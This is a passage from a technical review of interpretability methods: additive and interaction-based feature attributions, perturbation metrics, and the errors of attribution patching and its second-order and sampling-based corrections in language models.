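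If the features instead have a correlation of 0.5, the partial-dependence curves stay flat and the supposed ceiling stays at zero. But x₁ and x₂ now tend to have the same sign, so their product is usually large when their squares are large. A multiple of x₁² + x₂², plus a constant, explains 64 per cent of the variance. At a correlation of 0.85 it explains 97 per cent, and at a correlation of 1 the product equals x₁², so an additive function reproduces it exactly on all inputs that occur. The true non-additive share falls from 100 per cent to zero as the correlation rises from 0 to 1, although the function and its mixed derivative stay the same.

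When features are correlated, an additive explanation can therefore predict the model's output well on realistic inputs and still fail when someone changes one feature and holds the other fixed. If the features are independent, these two tests give the same answer. At a correlation of 1, x₁² matches the output exactly on realistic inputs, but no longer does if a user sets only x₂ to zero.

Selbæk and Hammer use the fitted coefficients to detect dependence between features. If the features are independent, fitting should not improve the partial-dependence sum, so an improvement on new data suggests dependence. In the synthetic designs without correlation, the relative gain from fitting was within 0.4 per cent of zero for three of the four model types and negative for the fourth, random forests. The gains ranged from 4 to 18 per cent at a correlation of 0.6, and from 4 to 59 per cent at 0.85.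 The largest came from neural networks and support vector machines. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that smooth models extrapolate badly to the unrealistic combinations that partial dependence creates, while trees only return values they learned from real data. The gain can reveal dependence but does not measure its strength.

They removed one real dataset because the partial-dependence sum for its support vector machine was so inaccurate that it dominated the averages. They admit that this discarded the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. They also explained the classifiers' probabilities rather than their logits, because tree models output probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, whose logits are infinite. On one dataset, where 60 per cent of predictions were exactly 0 or 1, capping the logits at a finite value produced an R² of −2.11.

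When features are correlated, a practical way to estimate the non-additive share is to fit a flexible additive model to the original model's outputs. The additive model's error on new data is an upper estimate of the share, since a better additive model might exist. Like every measure of this kind, it applies to the distribution of the data and not to arbitrary removals of features.

### Three ways to remove a feature

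When features are correlated, the meaning of an interaction depends on what replaces an absent feature. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three options. *Baseline* removal inserts a fixed value. *Marginal* removal averages over values drawn from the data regardless of the remaining features. *Conditional* removal averages only over values that are plausible given the remaining features. Each option gives a different functional ANOVA. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions coincide. The baseline version then agrees with them if the baseline is the average input and each feature enters every term of the model at most linearly.

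The linear model x₁ + 3x₂ shows the difference. Let both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α, and explain the input (1, 1). With zero-baseline or marginal removal, the effects are 1 and 3 and the interaction is zero. With conditional removal, learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to α. The single-feature effects become 1 + 3α and 3 + α, and since the total is still 4, the interaction is −4α. Kumar and colleagues obtain Shapley values of 1 + α and 3 − α, with residuals of length 2α. Because the model has no interaction, these residuals come from the correlation in the data.

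Fumagalli and colleagues tested a model with four correlated features that ignores the fourth. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional removal gave the ignored feature, on its own, about the same effect as each of the other three, because its value helps predict theirs. Each feature's conditional effect was small when all the others were present, since they already supplied most of the information.

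Baseline or marginal removal is better for claims about the model's function, such as what happens when a user replaces an entry, even though it evaluates the model at unlikely inputs. Conditional removal suits questions about how much a feature reveals about the output, but it weakens the test based on generalized additive models. Enouen and Liu prove that, with conditional removal, SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis exactly when the functional ANOVA contains no interactions. They also prove that an additive model can have such interactions when its features are correlated. The linear model above is an example, so it would pass their test but violate the condition of their theorem.

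### Infidelity

Faithfulness metrics also average over perturbations. The most direct one is *infidelity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It is the mean squared gap between the predicted and the actual output change under a random perturbation I:

infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here Φ contains one number per feature, in units of a slope. Multiplying that number by the feature's distance from a baseline gives the feature's contribution relative to that baseline.

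The distribution of I determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that if I always moves the input to the baseline, every complete attribution has zero infidelity. If I changes one feature by a tiny amount, the gradient is optimal. If it removes one feature at a time, occlusion is optimal. If it removes random subsets of features, drawn with the weights from the Shapley regression, the Shapley value is optimal.

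| Contributions of x₁ and x₂ | Infidelity, one feature removed | Both removed | All three removals equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: 8 and 10 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| Shapley value: 5 and 7 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Lowest in the last column: 6 and 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No scores can bring the infidelity in the last column below J²/9, which is 4 here. An infidelity above zero may therefore come from the model's interactions rather than a poor method. Judging a method requires comparing its infidelity with the lowest value any scores can reach for the same perturbations.

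### A test of the metrics

Selbæk and Hammer also checked whether quality metrics score a damaged explanation lower than an intact one. They took the curves from each method and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times each curve's own variation. In a final version, they instead shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps every effect size but assigns it to the wrong feature value. The table shows how often each metric scored the intact explanation higher on the real datasets. Guessing would give 0.5.

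| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| R² of the rebuilt predictions | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Faithfulness correlation removes random subsets of features and correlates their summed scores with the changes in output. It did slightly better than Selbæk and Hammer's own metric, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sparseness and complexity gave the damaged explanations better scores throughout. Both favor explanations that concentrate on few features, and noise tends to inflate a few feature scores at random. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, so the result is evidence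 against using them as general measures of quality.

Infidelity usually detected noise but rated shuffled explanations better than intact ones about two-thirds of the time. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because it mostly tests the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves. Their perturbations offer a more specific reason. They were small random changes, with a standard deviation 0.2 times that of each feature, and for small changes the optimal explanation is the gradient. The curves in the test, however, describe contributions relative to an average. For the model 2x, where x averages zero, the contribution is 2x and the slope is 2 everywhere. If the contributions enter the formula in place of slopes, shuffling them among the inputs leaves the average squared gap from 2 unchanged, while adding noise widens it. This would explain why infidelity can miss shuffling, but not why it rates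 shuffled explanations better. The failure therefore counts against this use of infidelity, but does not show that the metric would fail with perturbations that remove whole features.

Passing the test is not enough to validate a metric either. Max-sensitivity, also from Yeh and colleagues, measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It did well on the test because noise and shuffling make the curves jagged. But the same researchers point out that an explanation that is the same for every input gets the best possible score, whatever the model does.

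## First-order errors in attribution patching of language models

Researchers can check an attribution in a language model by replacing one internal activation with another value, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much the output changes. This gives them the component's true effect, which they can use to calculate the error of any estimate that takes less compute.

### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

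A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its components include attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and neurons, which process information at a single position. To find out which components produce a behaviour, researchers compare two prompts. In one pair from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the first prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Jessica". In the second prompt, Ashley gives the drink, so the recipient could also be Michael. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

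Activation patching measures the effect of one component in three runs:

1. Run the model on the first prompt. Record the output f, such as the log-probability of "Jessica", and the component's activation a.
2. Run the model on the second prompt and record the same component's activation there, a + δ.
3. Run the first prompt again, but set the component to a + δ and let all later layers recompute.

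The effect is the change in output between the first and third runs:

Δ = f(a + δ) − f(a)

Activation patching is therefore occlusion inside the network, and the second prompt supplies the baseline.

The first two runs serve every component, but each component needs its own third run. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Attribution patching* replaces the third run with a linear estimate:

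Δ̂ = ∇f(a) · δ

Attribution patching estimates every component's effect with two forward passes and one backward pass, because the backward pass computes the gradients for all components at once. Kramár and colleagues then measure exactly the components with the largest estimates. This corrects overestimates, but a component whose estimate is too low to be selected is never checked, so underestimates do more harm.

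Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂² + 3x₁x₂, are the activations of two components, with values (1, 2) on the first prompt and (0, 0) on the second. Patching the second prompt's value into the first changes f by −8 for x₁ and −10 for x₂, which are the occlusion scores with the sign reversed. The linear estimates of these effects are −8 and −14, which are the gradient-times-input scores with the sign reversed. The estimate for x₂ is off by 4 because it ignores the curvature of the x₂² term.

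### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of the estimate into two parts:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

Here H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the component's activation, taken at a. The remainder Φ arises because the Hessian changes between a and a + δ. If it changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, then |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6. The proof starts from the exact integral for the first-order remainder, which weights the Hessian at a + tδ by 1 − t. Replacing that Hessian with H introduces an error of at most L₃t‖δ‖, and the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6.

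Two backward passes are enough to compute the quadratic term without forming the whole Hessian. The first gives the gradient g. The dot product of g and δ is a single number, and a second backward pass through that number gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Taking the dot product of Hδ with δ gives δᵀHδ. For x₂ in the running example, half of this is ½ · 2 · (−2)² = 4, and adding it to the first-order estimate of −14 gives the exact effect of −10.

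If δ is large, Φ may be too large to ignore. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the path from a to a + δ into K equal steps, apply the second-order estimate to each and add the results. Each of the K steps has a remainder of at most L₃(‖δ‖/K)³/6, so the bound on the total remainder falls as 1/K².

A single step may not be enough, for example when an attention head divides its attention between two tokens. Its weight on one of the tokens is σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and z is the difference between the two attention scores. If z is 6 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The linear estimate is only −0.015 because the curve is almost flat at z = 6. One second-order step gives −0.059, and five second-order steps give −0.488.

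The true value of L₃ is unknown for real networks, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from Hessian-vector products at three points on each path. The resulting bound on Φ held for 82 per cent of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Because L₃ is estimated from samples, it can be too low, so the bound indicates the size of the error but does not guarantee a limit on it.

### Results for the most important components

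Zhang and Wang compared their estimates with exact activation patching on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average absolute error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Besides IOI, they used simple factual completions and Greater-Than, a task that gives the model the year a war began and requires it to supply a later year for the war's end.

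| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

Over all fourteen combinations of model and task in Zhang and Wang's main results, one step reduced this error by a median of about 26 per cent. The reduction was between 4 and 92 per cent in thirteen of them, and on Pythia-410M IOI the error more than doubled. These results do not support Zhang and Wang's claim that one step reduces the error by 72 to 90 per cent on attention heads.

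The 72 to 90 per cent range matches a different measure in the paper's appendix, the median relative error over all heads and prompts. On that measure, one step lowered the error from 4.1 to 1.1 per cent in Pythia-410M and from 5.4 to 0.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The typical head was thus easy to estimate even before the step. The few heads with large effects, which researchers are looking for, have larger errors that are harder to correct.

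Zhang and Wang attribute the failure on Pythia-410M IOI to displacements too large for a single step. Taking more steps reduces the error, but only to about 18 per cent, even though the bound keeps falling as 1/K². Integrated Gradients, applied to one head at a time along the same path, also levels off, with an error of 17.26 per cent at 10 steps and 18.47 per cent at 35. Because Integrated Gradients is complete, it should reproduce activation patching exactly with enough steps. The remaining error therefore probably has a source other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the code for the estimates and the code for the reference values. The same may be true of the factual tasks, where the error of both methods levels off at about 40 per cent for Gemma-2-2B.

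One GPT-2 head, which detects repeated names, has a true effect of 0.765 on IOI, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a search that kept the top 20 would have missed it. One second-order step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The same search would then find the head, although more than half of the original error remains.

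### Flagging unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term to warn of bad estimates. Their *reliability score* divides its size by the size of the linear estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score near 1 means curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. For the head that detects repeated names, the score is 1.32.

In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of them. The flagged group contained 89 per cent of the components whose estimate was off by more than half (recall), but only 36 per cent of the flagged components were that far off (precision). About 16 per cent of all components therefore had such errors, so a flagged component was roughly twice as likely to have one as a component picked at random. The score performed much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest displacements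 or effects.

In one proposed workflow, researchers estimate all effects, flag the doubtful ones and correct only those. The reported result on GPT-2 IOI is 97 per cent of the full improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. The score used for flagging already contains δᵀHδ, so anyone who has computed it for every component can add the one-step correction to every estimate with negligible extra computation. Flagging can save time only when the correction takes several steps.

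### AtP* and the source of the curvature

Kramár and colleagues had already found two ways attribution patching misses important components, and they built AtP* to address both. One is saturation, as in the example of the attention head with z = 6. An attention score is the dot product of two vectors, a *query* from the position that receives information and a *key* from the position that supplies it. When either vector changes, AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this would give the full change in the weight, −0.498. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

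The other problem is cancellation. Suppose that a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect part by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. *GradDrop*, the second part of AtP*, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so the direct and indirect parts do not cancel in every estimate. It needs one backward pass per layer.

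Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* and similar fixes are incomplete because they use only the curvature at the component itself, while most of the error arises later in the network. As evidence, they compared the second derivative of the whole network with that of a neuron's own activation function. The network's was 2 to 66 times as large, the two were almost uncorrelated, and a correction based on the activation function alone left errors above 750 per cent.

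I don't find this evidence convincing for neurons. If a neuron turns its input z into h(z), the chain rule gives

d²f/dz² = f′ · h″ + f″ · (h′)²

where f′ and f″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The neuron's own curvature h″ enters only after multiplication by f′, the slope of the rest of the network, which differs from neuron to neuron. Zhang and Wang's comparison uses h″ alone, so it would show a mismatch even if the rest of the network were perfectly linear.

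Zhang and Wang's results suggest that most of the error for neurons arises between a neuron's input and its output. Patching the input has the same true effect as patching the output, because the new input produces the new output. Yet in Pythia-410M the median error was 35.2 per cent for estimates based on the inputs and 4.3 per cent for estimates based on the outputs. The second-order correction lowered the input-based error only to 11.7 per cent, so using the outputs is more accurate and requires no extra computation. Kramár and colleagues used the outputs for this reason. Zhang and Wang's explanation is sound for attention heads, because they patch a head's output and any curvature must come from later in the model.

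Zhang and Wang also tested AtP*. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, the error was 4.4 per cent for attribution patching, 2.9 for AtP* and 1.0 for their own correction. However, they had no official code for AtP* and wrote their own version. They describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradient of components whose activation region changes, which differs from the procedure Kramár and colleagues describe, and they list it as needing one backward pass. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

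### Learning the errors from exact measurements

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang returned to the problem with a different approach, called Guided-AP. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measure a small sample of components exactly and use the errors in those components' estimates to correct the rest.

On a single prompt, the correction relies on many errors having the same sign. Zhang and colleagues allow 256 exact measurements for each layer of neurons. They use 64 on a sample that covers small and large estimates equally, then add the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. They use the other 192 on the largest remaining estimates. The table shows the results for IOI on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. It reports error as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

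| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact measurement of all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. This is a serious problem for the second-order method, whose purpose is to avoid exact measurements. Modern hardware can patch many components in one batch. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

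Guided-AP outperformed measuring only the largest estimates by 17 to 26 per cent on three tasks with Gemma-2-9B, and by 14 to 18 per cent on Qwen3-32B. The errors were already small, and both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B, so the gain matters mainly to people who need accurate numbers for the other neurons. The correction also requires a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

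The method can also use measurements from some prompts to correct estimates on others, because the estimate for a given head tends to err in the same direction each time. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and used them to correct the estimates of each head's average effect on 100 new prompts. For factual completion, this reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent in two models. For IOI on Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 per cent. One possible reason is that they measured each head only on prompts where its estimate was among the largest, and its errors on those prompts may not be typical. In the cases where the correction helps, they project that it must be used on roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves more computation than the measurements required.

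### Several components at once

All these methods estimate the effect of patching one component while the others keep their values. Even when the estimates are exact, their sum therefore counts each interaction once for every component involved, as with occlusion. In the running example, the corrected estimates of −8 and −10 are exact, but their sum overstates the effect of patching both components by 6. The reliability scores, 0 for x₁ and 0.29 for x₂, do not reveal this error.

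Zhang and Wang acknowledge that they leave out the cross terms δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ between components i and j. They argue that researchers usually rank components by their separate effects, which the cross terms do not change. They also say that measuring the terms for n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products, but n are enough, because multiplying the joint Hessian by one component's displacement gives its cross terms with all the others.

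Cross terms between heads can be much larger than a head's own curvature. For IOI on Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues combined each head's cross terms by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, then divided the result by the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152, about a thirteenfold increase. Having more heads adds more cross terms, but if all the terms were the same size, this would have raised the ratio only sixfold. Cross terms can have opposite signs, so they may partly cancel when many heads change together.

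The cross terms also affect how fast the second-order correction can be. Zhang and Wang describe a version that computes Hδ once for all components and uses each component's part of the result, but that part includes the component's cross terms. In the running example, this version adds 3 to the estimate for x₁ and 7 to the estimate for x₂, giving effects of −5 and −7. Apart from the sign, these are the Shapley values. They add up to the correct −12, but they are not the effects of −8 and −10 that activation patching measures. Getting those effects requires a separate product for each component, and exact patching is then likely to be faster.

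Kramár and colleagues also rely on additivity when they look for components that AtP* has missed. They patch random subsets of the remaining components and infer an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among them. They assume that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of the effects of patching each component separately.

### Backup components

Additivity fails most clearly when a network has redundant components. Some attention heads, called backup heads, become active only when another head with the same function stops working. This kind of compensation is called self-repair. If either of two heads can supply the answer, the pair behaves like an OR gate, and both heads appear unimportant when removed one at a time. Estimating their separate effects more accurately doesn't help, because those effects really are close to zero.

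*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect inside single attention heads. In its example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If one of the first two tokens loses its attention score, the softmax function moves that token's weight to the other, because the weights must sum to 1, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when both tokens lose their scores.

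The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let sⱼ be the weight on token j and gⱼ the slope of the model's output with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the attention score of token j is then

sⱼ · Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), over all other tokens k

If all tokens with substantial weight contribute equally, every difference gⱼ − gₖ between them is zero. Edin and colleagues found dozens to more than a thousand such cases in every input they examined, though the count depends on the thresholds they chose.

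Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass so that the gradient approximates the effect of changing several interacting parts together. It has three components:

- It computes the softmax gradient from flatter weights, so that tokens with different values enter the sum and the gradient no longer vanishes.
- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. This factor normally boosts the remaining components when one is removed.
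- It halves the gradient at products of two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 180, but the linear estimate of the change from zero is 360.

The softmax change, which deals with the newly found effect, contributes least. On yes-or-no questions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GIM's comprehensiveness score was 0.69. It dropped to 0.36 without the change to layer normalisation, to 0.45 without the halving, and to 0.68 without the softmax change. Edin and colleagues also call it naive to assume that every perturbation affects all interacting attention scores.

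Zhang and Wang found that GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2 IOI, GIM had an error of 54.71 per cent, compared with 18.07 per cent for plain attribution patching. But they measured error against the effect of patching one component alone, which GIM, by design, does not estimate. They accept that the result does not count against GIM's intended use.

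A better test of joint effects is to keep only the highest-scoring connections, disable all the others at once and measure how much of the model's performance remains. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does this for circuits of different sizes, and both groups report results on its public test set. GIM often chose a better set of components than the five-step correction, although it was worse at estimating separate effects. For IOI on Gemma-2-2B, GIM scored 3.54 and the five-step correction 2.15, where higher is better, but GIM's error on the top five heads was 25.65 per cent, compared with 6.58 per cent for the five-step correction. GIM also scored higher in four of the other five settings that both groups report, and the two were level on GPT-2 IOI.

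The second-order correction does better on the benchmark's second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores. On this measure, GIM did about as well as a version of attribution patching based on Integrated Gradients, while the five-step correction beat that version in five of six settings. GIM's advantage may therefore depend on distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones.

### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

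Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, trace how learned features inside a language model influence one another on a single prompt. They avoid part of the model's nonlinearity by fixing every attention weight at its value for that prompt. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of *values*, the vectors that carry information from each position. With the weights fixed, this sum is linear in the values, so the gradient gives exact effects for this step. Zhang and Wang point out that this exactness does not extend to the whole attention mechanism, in which queries and keys also change.

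Suppose that a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and the token's value is 10, so the token contributes 9. On a second prompt, the weight is 0.1 and the value is 2, so the contribution drops by 8.8, to 0.2. Changing only the value would lower the contribution by 7.2, and changing only the weight would lower it by 8. These two drops add up to 15.2, which exceeds the actual drop by the interaction effect of 6.4. A graph with fixed attention includes only the 7.2, so it can show what information the head moved, but not why the head attended to that token. Edin and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier attribution method that also froze attention weights.

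Estimates for single features can be accurate without freezing attention. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 learned features at each of two layers of GPT-2 without freezing anything. The linear estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher, probably because a single feature usually changes the activations very little. This result, too, covers only patching one feature at a time.

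Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers added attention back by decomposing the attention scores. If a query is a sum of contributions from features at one position, and a key is a similar sum at another, their dot product is a sum over pairs of features. With a baseline of zero, each term is the interaction effect of its pair. The pairs explain an attention score, but the softmax still turns the scores into weights, and attention to one position can still substitute for attention to another with similar values.

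## Explanations that report interactions

An exact explanation of the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂² + 3x₁x₂ at (1, 2), needs three numbers: 2 for x₁, 4 for x₂ and 6 for the pair. With n features, it can need 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Methods that report interactions therefore report only some of these numbers and differ in what they do with the rest.

### Four interaction indices

An interaction index gives a score to every set of up to k features. The usual choice is k = 2, which means single features and pairs. For a pair i and j, let D(S) be the four-corner difference when the features in S are also present:

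D(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

When S is empty, this equals J({i, j}). If larger interactions also include both i and j, D(S) changes with S, so an index has to average it over S in some way.

The *Shapley interaction index*, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, treats i and j as one block. It adds the block and the other features in every possible order and averages D(S), where S contains the features that enter before the block. For a single feature, the index is the ordinary Shapley value, but the index does not satisfy completeness. In the running example, the scores are 5, 7 and 6, which add up to 18 instead of 12.

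The *Shapley-Taylor index* (Dhamdhere and colleagues, 2020) keeps i and j separate, and S contains the features that enter before both of them. With k = 2, each feature's own score is its single-feature effect ψ(i), and the index divides the interaction of any larger set equally among the pairs inside it, so the scores are complete.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai and colleagues, 2023) extends the regression that produces the Shapley value. It fits one score per feature and one per pair to the outputs of the masked inputs, using the same weights and requiring an exact fit at the baseline and the input. This preserves completeness and gives the best weighted fit, but a feature's own score can differ from ψ(i).

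*Integrated Hessians* (Janizek and colleagues, 2021) applies Integrated Gradients twice. The Integrated Gradients score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so it has Integrated Gradients scores of its own. For two different features this gives

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(b + st(x − b)) ds dt

Adding up Γᵢⱼ over all j, including j = i, returns the Integrated Gradients score of i.

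The four methods explain the product x₁x₂x₃ differently. At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the output is 1, which is entirely due to the three-way interaction.

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |

D(S) for a pair is 1 if the third feature is present and 0 if not. The first pair score is 1/2 because the third feature enters before the other two in half of the orders when those two enter as a block. The second is 1/3 because the third feature enters before both of them in a third of the orders when they enter separately. Faith-Shap gives the same pair score as the Shapley interaction index here, but this is a coincidence of having only three features. For a product of four features, the pair scores in the order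 of the table are 1/3, 1/6, 3/10 and 1/8.

Faith-Shap's negative scores are hard to interpret because no feature ever lowers the output. They are corrections that make the overall fit as good as possible. Integrated Hessians assigns a third of the product to the features individually, although none of them has any effect alone. In the running example, it gives 3.5 to x₁, 5.5 to x₂ and 3 to the pair, so half of the interaction ends up in the single-feature scores. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli call this leakage in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026). Because Integrated Hessians requires second derivatives, Janizek and colleagues replaced the ReLU with softplus.

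### What a list of pairs leaves out

The Shapley-Taylor scores of x₁x₂x₃ are identical to those of (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/3, which has only three pairwise interactions. Removing one feature lowers the output to 0 in the first model and to 1/3 in the second. A reader can't distinguish the two models from their pairwise scores, just as a reader couldn't distinguish the running example from a linear model using the scores 5 and 7.

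The lower bound on the error also returns one level up. Let e with a subscript be the subset error of any explanation that has scores for single features and pairs. Every such score cancels in the alternating sum

e₁₂₃ − e₁₂ − e₁₃ − e₂₃ + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ = J({1, 2, 3})

so at least one of the seven errors is |J|/7 or more. Completeness sets e₁₂₃ to zero and raises the bound to |J|/6. Faith-Shap reaches that bound on the three-feature product, with errors of 1/6 for every single feature and −1/6 for every pair. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features but off by 1/3 for pairs. In general, an explanation that stops at order k has a largest error of at least |J(S)| / (2^(k+1) − 1) for any set S of k + 1 features.

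The bound shrinks as k grows, but how much the user gains from the extra terms depends on the model. For an AND of 20 features, Shapley-Taylor gives each of the 190 pairs a score of 1/190. With ten features present, the true output is 0. The pair scores predict 45/190, or 0.24, which is closer than the 0.5 that Shapley values predict. But when one feature is removed from the full input, the output drops by 1, while the pair scores predict a drop of 0.1 and Shapley values predict 0.05.

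### The Metagame: interactions inside an attribution

Baniecki and colleagues start from the attribution instead of the model. They take any method that gives feature i a score φᵢ and ask how this score changes as the other features are added. Feature i is always present, and the other features are the players in a cooperative game whose payoff is φᵢ. The Shapley value of feature j in this game is the *meta-attribution* of j to i. The score i has when it is the only feature present is its own effect. The own effect and the meta-attributions to i add up to φᵢ.

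In the running example, the Shapley value of x₁ is 5. It would be 2 with x₂ absent, so x₂ contributes 3. Likewise, the Shapley value of x₂ is 7 and would be 4 with x₁ absent, so x₁ contributes 3. These two contributions add up to the interaction of 6. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, for the Shapley value, the meta-attributions in the two directions always add up to the Shapley-Taylor score of the pair. Keeping feature i present prevents the leakage that occurs in Integrated Hessians.

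The method also applies to scores based on gradients or attention, which interaction indices cannot use directly. However, it guarantees only that the parts add up to the score, so any errors in the score remain in the parts. In the running example, gradient times input gives 8 and 14, which the method splits into 2 + 6 and 8 + 6. The two contributions between features total 12, twice the interaction, and x₂'s own effect is 8 instead of 4.

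The direction of a meta-attribution also needs careful interpretation. Both directions are always equal for the Shapley value, but they can differ for Integrated Gradients. In x₁ + x₁x₂², the example that Baniecki and colleagues use, Integrated Gradients assigns a third of the interaction to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. This ratio depends on how the data are recorded, so the asymmetry is not evidence that one feature acts on another inside the model.

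The experiments cover three kinds of model, including language models. For these, Baniecki and colleagues combined the method with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and applied it to Gemma 3. In a prompt about a vegan recipe, it identified "honey" and "butter" as an interacting pair. The researchers describe the language-model experiments as a qualitative showcase on a few prompts and say that a rigorous comparison would need faithfulness tests.

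The second experiment used encoders such as CLIP, which measure how well a caption matches an image. The test puts four photographs into a grid, uses a caption that names some of the objects in them, and checks what fraction of each word's score lies on the correct photograph. Random scores get 0.25.

| Method, on CLIP | 1 object | 2 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, one score per patch | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
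| Grad-ECLIP with meta-attributions | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| exCLIP, an existing second-order method | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The interaction terms produce the gain over plain Grad-ECLIP, but the test's design almost guarantees it. A method with one map for the whole caption has to use that map for all four words. Its shares on the four photographs add up to 1, so its average is 0.25 however good the map is. The other second-order methods are a fairer comparison. Against exCLIP, meta-attributions of Grad-ECLIP are about level on CLIP and worse on the larger MetaCLIP-2, at 0.80 to 0.86 with four objects, although Baniecki and colleagues note that exCLIP takes much longer to compute. Neither this test nor the earlier one with boxes drawn around objects measures faithfulness.

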